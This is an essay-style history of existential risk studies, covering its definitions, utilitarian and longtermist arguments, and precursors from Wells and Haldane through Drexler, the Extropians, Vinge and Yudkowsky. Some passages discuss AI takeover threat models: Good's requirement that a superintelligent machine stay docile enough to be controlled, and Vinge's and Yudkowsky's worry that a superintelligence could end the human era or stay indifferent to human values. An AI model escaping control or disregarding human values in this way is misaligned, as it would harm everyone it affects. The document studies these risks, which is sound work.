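# Existential risk studies: its origins and its ties to techno-utopian goals

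## What existential risk studies is and what the dispute is about

Existential risk studies is the academic field that examines how humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its prospects, and what people could do to prevent it. Its researchers study dangers such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Cremer and Kemp list four aims of the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021): to identify the risks, to map their possible causes, to understand what such a catastrophe would mean ethically, and to find ways of preventing or limiting it. It is harder to study existential risk than earthquakes without a theory of what makes the future valuable, because the founding definition of "existential risk" already contains a view of what humanity stands to lose. Critics and defenders of the field disagree about that view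 and about how far it has shaped the research.

### Who works in the field

Nobody has a reliable count of existential risk researchers, because few institutions use the field's terms to describe themselves and much of the work circulates as reports, shared documents and forum posts that academic databases miss. Sundaram and Mani (2025) give these reasons in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned.

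For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The yearly number had grown from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, which is still very little for such a large subject. These figures are too high, since some of the documents mention the terms only in passing and others use them in another sense, such as the danger an illness poses to one patient. The team kept 1,105 documents for its review.

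Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60% of the publications. About three quarters of authors are men, judging by software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Many of those ten work or have worked at one of four organisations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed. Several members of Jehn's team belong to the Alliance or the Cambridge centre, so this analysis comes from insiders, although they have published their data and code.

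Philosophers wrote much of the early work, and climate scientists, food researchers and biosecurity specialists have since joined the field. Many of the researchers share a moral outlook. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field up to 2020, Beard and Torres (2024) guess that a large part of its scholars, "maybe a significant majority", are effective altruists with longtermist convictions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

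### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the simplest of the field's terms: no humans remain alive. A large enough asteroid could bring it about.

A global catastrophe does serious harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population, a figure that Sundaram and Mani adopt while admitting that it is arbitrary. They count the Black Death of the fourteenth century as having crossed it. The influenza of 1918 fell short, killing at most 5.4%, as did COVID-19, which killed about 0.25% even at 20 million deaths, the upper estimate they give.

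An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent world dictatorship would qualify, even if billions of people survived under it.

Few people would dispute that the asteroid and the dictatorship count. The word "prospects" is harder to apply, because somebody has to say what those prospects are. Cremer and Kemp offer a test case in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. He defines technological maturity as having capabilities close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. The billion-year society never reaches that level, so his definition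 puts its permanent stagnation in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Many other people would see a billion good years as a far greater success than they had any reason to hope for.

Cremer and Kemp overstate slightly when they complain that the definition makes the two outcomes morally equivalent. Two things can belong to one category without being equally bad, and anyone who adds up good lives will rank a billion years of them well above extinction next year. Still, anyone who accepts the definition has to call the billion-year society some kind of catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp expect most people to disagree. They have little survey evidence for this and call for more.

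Other definitions would not count the billion-year society as an existential catastrophe, provided that it keeps roughly the standard of living that people have now. Sundaram and Mani, writing for disaster managers, confine existential risk to human extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has used a definition that covers extinction and also the death of so many people that the survivors could not rebuild society to current standards of living.

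### Two reasons to prevent extinction

The two reasons to prevent extinction are that it would kill everyone alive and that it would prevent everything that could come later. Nick Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage, all associated with effective altruism, accept both but give the second more weight. They write, in a passage that Beard and Torres quote, that billions of painful deaths would be very bad, but that the worst thing about extinction is "that there would be no future generations".

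The deaths of eight billion people would be a disaster even without any special ethical theory. Beard and Torres observe that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, and even allowing it, although most consider it a less serious wrong than utilitarians do. The loss of humanity's future is more contentious because it raises the question of whether anything bad happens when people who could have existed never do.

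Total utilitarians answer yes. They think the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, counting people who could be created, so a happy life that never begins is a loss in the same sense as a happy life cut short. People who hold person-affecting views disagree, because they think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, in an often-quoted line, that utilitarians "are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If everyone alive freely decided to have no children and then lived long, contented lives, humanity would end. A total utilitarian would see this as an immense loss, but on a strict person-affecting view nobody would be worse off.

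The size of that loss depends on how many people the future could hold, which depends in turn on technology. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity survived on Earth for another 10 million years. At the same rate, the billion-year society would contain about 50,000 trillion. Bostrom conjectures that if humans settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, 10²³ people could live there in each century. That is two million times as many people in one century as the billion-year society would have in its whole history. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being and finds these numbers credible will regard the billion good years as almost nothing compared with what humanity gave up for them.

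### The techno-utopian answer

In this picture of the future, the emphasis on the number of lives comes from total utilitarianism, and the emphasis on their quality comes from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human biological limits. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives, greater intelligence and deeper kinds of happiness. They hope this will eventually lead to posthumans, possible future beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. The billion-year society disappoints transhumanists, however many people it contained, because its members never find out what such lives would be like. People who aren't utilitarians can share this disappointment. If progress stopped for good, a person alive today who hopes for medicine that halts ageing would lose something, and that loss can matter on a person-affecting view.

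Strong longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future usually outweighs present concerns. Cremer and Kemp call the combination of this view with total utilitarianism and transhumanism the "techno-utopian approach." It holds that a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, that losing that future would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today have an overwhelming duty to prevent the loss. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, a simplified pattern that individual authors match only in part. Many of the researchers it describes reject the label, partly because they consider "utopian" derogatory and think it suggests more optimism about technology than they have.

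This is one version of the second reason against extinction, and there are others. A person might think extinction bad because it would end the raising of children, music, scientific discovery, or the slow repair of old injustices. Nearly all of that could continue in the billion-year society. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, has also appealed to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation, neither of which requires anyone to leave Earth.

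Defenders of longtermism can therefore say that their view does not depend on transhumanism, and Beard and Torres agree that effective altruism has no built-in commitment to it. The argument works for anything a person values, so long as a bigger future contains more of it. But the biggest futures are those with settlements among the stars, so the argument still favors advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp similarly point out that calculations ranking the far future above saving millions of people today often assume continued technological development and interstellar settlement.

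Those calculations use expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that the low-technology society can either stay as it is or develop a set of powerful and dangerous inventions. Its billion good years have a value of 1, and extinction has a value of 0. The inventions have one chance in ten of leading to a vast posthuman future and nine chances in ten of killing everyone. If the vast future is worth 1,000, the gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100, a hundred times the value of staying the same. If the vast future is worth only 5, the gamble has an expected value of 0.5, and staying the same is better. Since the odds are the same in both cases, the decision depends only on how much better than a billion good years one takes the technological future to be.

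The example is artificial, and it would be unfair to attribute such a gamble to the field's founders. According to Jehn and colleagues, Bostrom argued in 2003 that humanity should make sure it reaches the age of space settlement safely rather than simply hurry towards it. A long delay for safety is compatible with his reasoning, but a permanent halt is not, because it scores 1 however safe it is.

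### Three questions and three waves

An astronomer who tracks asteroids doesn't have to settle the ethical question of whether the billion-year society is a catastrophe or a success. The question matters to the field as a whole because critics, including Cremer and Kemp, argue that the field's original answer has influenced which dangers researchers study and which remedies they propose. Their criticism raises three questions: where the field came from, how its founding argument tied human survival to technological progress, and whether that tie skews the field's priorities.

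Beard and Torres divide the history of existential risk studies into three waves, a division that later writers have borrowed. They treat novelists who imagined the end of humanity and scientists who warned about nuclear weapons and pollution as forerunners. The first wave begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper and rests on transhumanism and total utilitarianism. The second developed alongside effective altruism after 2009 and relies on longtermism and expected value. Researchers in the third wave come from a wider range of disciplines and hold more varied moral views. They pay less attention to single triggers, such as an asteroid or a virus, and more to the weaknesses in global systems that let a shock spread.

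Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not schools or social groups, that many scholars have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind, and that no wave has replaced the one before. The boundaries are also loose. Sundaram and Mani, summarising the same history, put Bostrom's early work in the second wave, apparently because they count the worried scientists as the first. The citation data also show that the waves overlap more than they succeed one another. Jehn and colleagues found that research on food security after a global disaster, a topic that took off only around 2015, shares many of its references with the field's founding texts, and that transhumanism still forms one of the literature's ten main clusters.

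## Human extinction and engineered futures in writing before 1986

Stories about the end of the world are as old as written stories, but in almost all of them something human survives, in an afterlife, in the mind of a god or in a new cycle of creation. Human extinction in the modern sense means that everyone dies from a cause scientists could in principle describe, nothing human survives, and the universe continues.

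### How human extinction became thinkable

Beard and Torres give four reasons why hardly anyone took this possibility seriously before the nineteenth century. Most naturalists believed that species could not die out, until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed in the 1790s that huge bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, which had died out. Most people also thought humans stood outside nature, so the extinction of other animals had no bearing on their own fate. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made that separation hard to maintain. Religious teaching about the last days dominated the subject even longer. And until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists did not agree on anything that could kill everyone, apart from the slow running-down of the universe implied by the second law of thermodynamics.

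Cuvier and Darwin made the idea of human extinction hard for an educated person to dismiss, but the idea is older than their work. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), finds naturalistic speculation about the end of humanity in the 1750s, before Cuvier was born. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the Earth. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel in which a plague and other disasters kill everyone but the narrator late in the twenty-first century, 33 years before Darwin's book.

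Historians disagree about how Darwin affected thinking about human extinction. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, argues that Darwin presented extinction as the ordinary, slow result of small changes, and so as something people might foresee and plan against. Moynihan thinks Darwin's early readers mistook evolution for steady improvement and worried more about degenerating than about dying out. Both accounts could be true of different readers.

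In *The Extinction of Man*, an essay from the 1890s, the English novelist H. G. Wells asked why humans should be an exception when so many dominant animals had vanished. He wrote that the fossil record contains no case of a truly dominant species succeeded by its own descendants. He proposed four possible causes of human extinction: giant land crabs, man-eating octopuses, ants that spread across the world, and a plague that kills everyone, where earlier plagues had killed 30% at most. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) describes his essays on the subject as not entirely serious. That description fits the octopuses, but researchers still study the risk of extinction by plague.

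### Futures beyond present humanity

Wells soon became much more hopeful. In January 1902 he gave a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, printed as *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913). He argued that scientists could work out the broad shape of the future by the same kind of inference that geologists had used to reconstruct a past nobody had witnessed. He thought individual lives would remain unpredictable but large populations would average out, just as the shape of a heap of sand is predictable even though the position of each grain is not. He expected a world state within a few centuries or a thousand years, followed by beings as far above present humans as humans are above their cold-blooded ancestors.

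Wells listed the ways this could fail: a collision with some mass from space, a disease that killed everyone, a poisoned atmosphere, new predators, a drug or a madness, and the cooling of the sun, which he found the most convincing. He admitted that science could not rule out any of them. "And yet one doesn't believe it," he told his audience, explaining that he had faith in the greatness of human destiny. He had also dropped his own argument from the fossils, since the great beings at the end of the lecture are humanity's descendants.

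Wells was equally sure that no society would ever become permanently stable. He criticised the French philosopher Auguste Comte for imagining a stable, cultured and happy order as the end of history. Wells thought the study of evolution had made any such order unbelievable. Cremer and Kemp's billion-year society is close to what Comte wanted.

The Russian cosmists, a loose group of thinkers who wanted humanity to control nature and move into space, treated extinction as a reason to act. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian, proposed that humanity unite to conquer death and use science to bring back everyone who had ever died. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of rocket theory, described in 1895 a structure around the sun to capture its energy. According to Moynihan, both men concluded that humanity could survive in the long run only by leaving Earth.

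The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was less sure that the future would turn out well. His *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924) expanded a talk he had given in Cambridge the year before. It begins with a battle he saw in 1915 and a new star, which he suggested might be the remains of a world whose inhabitants had carried out "a too successful experiment" with radioactivity. Most of the essay concerns biology. Haldane imagined an undergraduate 150 years later writing a history of ectogenesis, the growth of babies outside the womb. In this history, scientists produce the first such child in 1951, and eventually fewer than 30% of British children are born in the old way. A small, selected group supplies the eggs and sperm, and Harper stresses that this scheme ties the essay to the eugenics movement.

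Haldane thought a sufficiently universal protest could still stop scientific research. He did not expect one, because capitalists wanted the profits and nations wanted the advantage over their rivals. He compared the danger to a baby with a box of matches, and hoped that wars would become so terrible that people would finally create a world government. If another war destroyed that chance, humanity would have to wait a couple of thousand years for the next, a delay he called negligible to a geologist. This assumes that civilisation always recovers, and Moynihan reports that by about 1930 Haldane had recognised that it might not. Even in 1924, Haldane would not predict whether humanity would survive its own powers, and he was optimistic only on the condition that morality kept up with them.

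J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a friend of Haldane's, went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He described hollow globes about ten miles across, built in space from asteroid material, each housing 20,000 to 30,000 people. At the end of their ordinary lives, people would have their brains moved into mechanical bodies, and the brains could then be linked into compound minds. Of the possible failures, he was most interested in a loss of ambition, in which people with enough food, health and amusement settle into a pleasant life and stop developing. He also considered a split in the species, in which the transformed minority would leave for space and manage the people on Earth like animals in a zoo, without their knowing it.

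Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and eighteen human species, of which present humans are the first. The misuse of atomic energy kills all but 35 of the First Men, and the Second Men descend from these survivors. Later species redesign their successors and move to Venus and then to Neptune, where the Last Men face the destruction of the sun and try to scatter the seeds of life among the stars. Stapledon offered the book as a myth, not a forecast. It is unusual in alternating disaster with progress, as each human species dies out permanently but humanity continues through its successors until the last species ends.

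The biologist Julian Huxley gave this line of thought its later name in his 1957 essay "Transhumanism". He envisioned much less machinery than Bernal did. He wrote that humanity could transcend itself as a whole species, while remaining human, by exploring its possibilities through science, education and better living conditions. He said little about extinction. The danger he named was population growth that would ruin these hopes, and he called for a common policy to prevent it.

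In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine." The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Despite this condition, he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine soon.

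Good's opening claim reverses the view of most people then writing about survival, who thought humanity was in danger because its scientists had already built too much.

### Scientists who asked for restraint

Harper recounts that some time after Hiroshima, Julian Huxley told a crowd of some 18,000 people at Madison Square Garden that a few hundred atomic bombs might usefully melt the polar ice and give the world a more pleasant climate. By contrast, many of the physicists who had worked on the bomb wanted fewer bombs.

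Researchers in Chicago helped to produce the Franck report of June 1945, in which scientists warned of an arms race and argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. According to Beard and Bronson, the same circle founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue appeared four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They hoped that an informed public would put pressure on politicians. The magazine's Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction, first appeared on the cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

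Two years later Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein, the geneticist Hermann Muller and other scientists issued the Russell–Einstein manifesto. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", with radioactive particles killing most people slowly. They urged governments to accept that a world war could serve no one's purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. Einstein had already gone further in a message that Beard and Torres quote, asking for a supranational organisation to have sole authority over such weapons.

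The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. Beard and Bronson credit the conferences with background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. They also point to how slowly nuclear weapons spread. President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 states would have them by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them, although as many as 56 may have been capable of starting a programme. Many governments therefore chose not to pursue nuclear weapons when they could have, but military alliances and cost must explain part of this, so it is hard to say how much credit the scientists deserve.

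A second group of scientists worried about the environment. The marine biologist Rachel Carson attacked the careless use of pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962) and called chemical contamination, along with nuclear war, the central problem of the age. Paul and Anne Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve, but famine on that scale did not follow.

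*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a more elaborate method, a computer model in which population, industry, pollution, food production and natural resources affect one another. The report was written for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists and officials. If existing trends continued, the model reached its limits within a hundred years, and population and industry then fell steeply. This was a prediction of collapse rather than extinction. The report proposed that societies stabilise population and physical capital at a level the planet can support. This was close to Comte's settled society, which Wells thought impossible and Bernal feared. Economists objected that the model left too little room for rising prices and new technology to relieve shortages.

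By the early 1980s atmospheric scientists had found a worse effect of nuclear war than radioactivity. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, lowering temperatures and causing harvests to fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. The idea drew on Luis and Walter Alvarez's 1980 proposal that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by darkening the sky with dust. Carl Sagan and four colleagues published their model of "nuclear winter" in *Science* in 1983. Sagan had already described the danger in a popular magazine and called human extinction a real possibility.

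The findings were controversial, and other modellers soon predicted a milder cooling. Sagan used the findings to argue for cutting arsenals to a size too small to cause a nuclear winter. Beard and Torres report that Mikhail Gorbachev later told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. The remark suggests that Sagan influenced Gorbachev, but a politician's compliment is weak evidence of his motives.

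These scientists generally wanted governments to prevent disasters. Beard and Torres observe that many of them opposed measures to help people survive disasters, such as civil defence and famine relief. The scientists doubted that these measures would work and feared that leaders who expected to survive a disaster would try less hard to prevent one. Beard and Torres find this position admirable in a campaigner but too narrow for managing risk, because prevention can fail.

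### Counting the people who would never live

Most of these warnings concerned people already alive. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had given another reason for concern a century earlier in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). An early total utilitarian, he accepted that a larger population could be better even if each member was slightly less happy. He added that for a utilitarian it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children, though people with strict person-affecting views see no loss in this case.

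The journalist Jonathan Schell also wrote at length about humanity's lost future in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Sidgwick had put no number on this loss, but Sagan soon estimated it in an article on the policy implications of nuclear winter. He assumed a stable population, lives of about a hundred years, and a future of ten million years, which is roughly how long a successful species lasts. That allows 100,000 successive populations of about 5 billion people each, or 500 trillion people in total. By this estimate, a nuclear war that caused extinction would lose a million times as many lives as one that killed 500 million people.

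Sagan's calculation requires no new technology. The people in it stay on Earth, live slightly longer than people do now and never become posthuman. Sagan was advocating disarmament, so the argument from the size of the future entered the nuclear debate as a reason for restraint.

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, gave the argument its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes:

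- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Nearly everyone would rank them in that order. Parfit then asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, which is the greater difference in deaths. Of the 4.8 billion people alive in 1984, the 99% war would kill about 4.75 billion, and extinction would kill only 48 million more.

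Parfit thought that the difference between the 99% war and extinction was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity doesn't destroy itself, everything so far may be a tiny fraction of civilised history. If a billion years were compressed into a day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take less than half a second. The descendants of those who survived the 99% war could still live through the rest of that time. In the total war, the deaths of the last 48 million people would also prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could have had.

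This becomes a moral conclusion only if that history would be worth having. Parfit named two groups who should think so. Utilitarians in Sidgwick's tradition would mourn the lost happiness. People who care more about science, the arts and moral progress, including the advance towards a just world community, would mourn the lost achievements. Parfit thought that progress in ethics might be especially great, because people had only recently begun to study it without relying on religion. A reader can therefore accept his answer without being a total utilitarian.

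Parfit's argument also depends on how likely survivors are to rebuild. Suppose that peace would secure the whole future, and leave aside the deaths in the war itself. If the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people have a 90% chance of rebuilding, the war removes a tenth of the expected future and killing the survivors removes the other nine tenths. If they have only a 10% chance, the shares are reversed, and the gap between peace and the 99% war is the larger one. Parfit's ranking of the two gaps therefore holds only if recovery is more likely than not, and his claim that one is "very much greater" holds only if recovery is very likely. This has given later researchers good reason to study how societies recover from collapse, whether or not they are interested in settling space.

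Cremer and Kemp's billion-year society would avoid most of the loss that Parfit describes if its arts, science and moral progress continued. By 1984, then, philosophers and scientists had a strong argument, independent of transhumanism, for treating extinction as far worse than other disasters.

### What the later field inherited

Moynihan traces a single change through these two and a half centuries, as people came to realise that value could be destroyed. In his account, they once assumed that whatever perished on Earth would return, or already existed on some other inhabited planet. Enlightenment thinkers learned to separate how the world is from how they would like it to be, and so could recognise that a universe without humans might contain nothing of value. Moynihan considers this one of humanity's crowning achievements, because people become fully responsible for their future only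 when they know they could lose it.

Beard and Torres describe a more fragmented history, in which novelists and worried scientists worked on separate disasters and no unified field existed until 2002. Some of Moynihan's evidence supports them. He notes that many people in the 1750s expected humans to evolve again, that the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace was confident in 1796 that civilisation would re-emerge after a comet strike, and that belief in the inevitable return of humanlike beings was still strong in 1918. The Enlightenment produced the concept of extinction, but few people regarded it as both permanent and urgent before nuclear weapons. Harper adds that Moynihan shares the technological optimism of some of his subjects, which may explain why his history moves so steadily towards present-day research.

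The evidence that earlier authors directly influenced later ones varies a great deal, and the order of publication alone does not establish it. There is good evidence for Parfit's influence, since Bostrom quoted his comparison in a 2013 paper on existential risk. Beard and Torres find that the first existential risk researchers mostly copied the concerned scientists' method, which was to start from one trigger, trace the steps from it to catastrophe, and look for a step to interrupt. The cosmologist Martin Rees, who helped to found the Cambridge centre, came to the subject from this tradition.

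The case that Wells, Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon influenced the field is weaker. Beard and Torres believe that reading speculative fiction early in life influenced many scholars in the field, which is plausible but hard to measure. Bostrom named Haldane, Bernal and Huxley as forerunners in his 2005 history of transhumanism, but that was three years after his founding paper, so transhumanists may have adopted these writers as forerunners later rather than started from their books. The link to the Russian cosmists looks weaker still.

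The two traditions overlapped. Russell answered Haldane's *Daedalus* in 1924 with a gloomier book, *Icarus*, and the physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel about atomic bombs the year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Wells, Haldane and Einstein all wanted some form of world government.

Of the futurist texts, Good's paper had the clearest influence on later writers. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, adopted his argument about self-improving machines and the phrase "intelligence explosion". They gave far more attention than Good had to his condition that the machine be docile.

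## Transhumanist circles and the first lists of risks, 1986–2001

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer Eric Drexler, made the case for nanotechnology, by which he meant building things by placing individual atoms and molecules. Drexler badly wanted this technology, but he also thought it could kill everything on Earth. Two decades earlier, I. J. Good had attached one condition to his hopes for an ultraintelligent machine. Drexler gave a whole chapter to the dangers of nanotechnology and another to strategies for surviving them.

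### Drexler's assemblers

The central device in the book is the assembler, a machine of molecular size that holds molecules in position until they bond. Living cells already contain a similar machine, the ribosome, which builds proteins by following the instructions on a strand of RNA. This persuaded Drexler that programmable molecular machines are physically possible. Assemblers would handle a far wider range of materials than ribosomes. They could also copy themselves from common substances, using fuel or sunlight, so a handful could become abundant within days and make almost anything very cheaply.

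Drexler expected cheap houses, cars and computers, and tiny machines that would repair human cells and let people live indefinitely. Better spacecraft would give people access to the asteroids, which contain enough material to build a thousand times the Earth's land area. He dismissed *The Limits to Growth* and similar work. He reports that one modeller, when asked at MIT in 1981, said his picture of the next century did not allow for even one breakthrough on the scale of aircraft or computers. Drexler still thought Malthus was right in the long run, because even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light would run short of resources within one or two thousand years if its population grew unchecked.

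Assemblers are dangerous because they can copy themselves, which is also what makes them cheap. Drexler imagined artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, crowding out real ones and covering the land with inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria could blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People in nanotechnology circles called this the "gray goo problem". A nuclear war requires rare isotopes and a lot of hardware, whereas a single speck made of ordinary elements might end all life. The general fear predates Drexler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, finds examples of it in every decade from the 1910s, but credits him with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

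Drexler described other dangers besides gray goo. Advanced AI systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. Governments might use AI or nanotechnology to arm themselves almost overnight, or to watch and drug whole populations. He was especially afraid of a totalitarian state that no longer needed workers, because it could kill its citizens without losing anything it valued.

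He considered the possible ways of stopping the research and rejected them all. Scientists who quit on principle would leave the work to others. A ban in the democracies would let a more repressive state take the lead. A worldwide treaty looked better to him, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with its own medical or commercial value, so negotiators would find no natural point at which to stop the research. Inspectors would also find a microscopic replicator or a piece of software much harder to detect than a reactor. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean fighting nuclear-armed powers and then trusting the winner to give up the technology too.

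Drexler proposed that the democracies keep their lead and use it to work on safety. Engineers could build assemblers that stop replicating after a fixed number of copies, or that need an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Experimenters would work in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would burn their contents if anyone tried to open them. These measures would allow time to build an "active shield" of defensive machines that would attack dangerous replicators as white blood cells attack bacteria. He also wanted activists to help bring about "selective, intelligently targeted delay" of the worst threats until the defences were ready.

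Drexler admitted that this plan includes a period of great danger. A destructive replicator is much simpler to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so the threat would probably come first. His main evidence that a shield could work is that living things have defended themselves against molecular invaders for a billion years. But immune systems often fail, and life continues because each failure kills an individual or, at worst, a species. If a shield for the whole biosphere failed even once, there might be no recovery. The plan also depends on the right governments being ahead, and Drexler accepted that they would then hold more concentrated power than anyone in history.

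In the late 1980s Drexler started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for these technologies. Some outsiders were unimpressed, and *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) calls the movement a cult and likens the book to its manifesto. Inside the movement, attention shifted away from accidents. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler co-wrote, treats accidents as manageable and deliberate abuse as a far greater problem. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* gives gray goo a more exact name, "global ecophagy", and calculates how fast it could spread. Replicators eating the biosphere would give off heat, so to avoid early detection they would have to work slowly, taking about twenty months to finish.

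By 2004 Drexler had concluded that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines (*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, 2004). He called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. Drexler's reasons for guiding a technology instead of banning it have held up much better than his example, and others soon applied them to AI.

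### Extropians and transhumanists

The Extropians were among Drexler's most eager readers. Max More and Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, naming it after their word for the opposite of entropy, and an email list followed in 1991. Its members argued about life extension, uploading minds into computers, free markets and machine intelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part. An email Bostrom sent to the list in 1996 caused a scandal when it resurfaced decades later.

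More's *Extropian Principles* committed the group to "expanding into the universe and advancing without end". Its guidance on risk was more an attitude than a policy. Extropians were to practise "dynamic optimism", which meant avoiding both blind faith and stagnant pessimism. Many members were libertarians who distrusted governments at least as much as they distrusted untested machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was gloomier. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a 1993 NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He built on Good's argument about self-improving machines but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans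 are the tools of rabbits. He named physical extinction as one possible result and cited Drexler's worry about governments that no longer need citizens.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity if it was technically possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He hoped that people might enhance their own minds with computers, so that at least some of the superhuman intelligences would start out human. Like Drexler, he went from claiming that nobody can stop a technology to asking which form of it should come first.

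Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to give transhumanism a more academic home, open to people of any political persuasion. Its founding statement, the *Transhumanist Declaration*, warned against losing the benefits of technology to technophobia and needless prohibitions. The Declaration added that it would also be "tragic if intelligent life went extinct because of some disaster or war" involving advanced technologies, but did not say which outcome would be worse. It called for systematic research into the long-term consequences of new technologies, which Bostrom went on to do.

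Beard and Torres explain this interest in danger by saying that transhumanists need the same technologies that could cause a catastrophe. Gene editing that slows ageing could also help someone design a pathogen. People who think such tools are optional can oppose them, but transhumanists had to ask how to develop them safely. Beard and Torres add that people gradually recognised the harms as they studied the benefits in the late 1990s. That may be true of the wider movement, but Drexler had described both in the same book more than a decade earlier.

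### From faster AI to safer AI

The gradual account fits Yudkowsky better. He was a teenager when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, and he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He wrote that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, which could then deal with any remaining problems. He was in a hurry partly because he feared that nanotechnology would arrive first and that people would use it for war.

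He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to accelerate the development of AI. Beard and Torres date the founding to 2005, but that is when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley and concentrated on the risks. Using the later date obscures the institute's original aim of accelerating AI.

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly right and then act on it. If so, nobody would need to make a superintelligence safe, because any mistake in its original goals would disappear as it got smarter. He then began to consider that there might be no moral truth that would move every possible mind. In that case, a machine could understand human morality perfectly well and remain indifferent to it.

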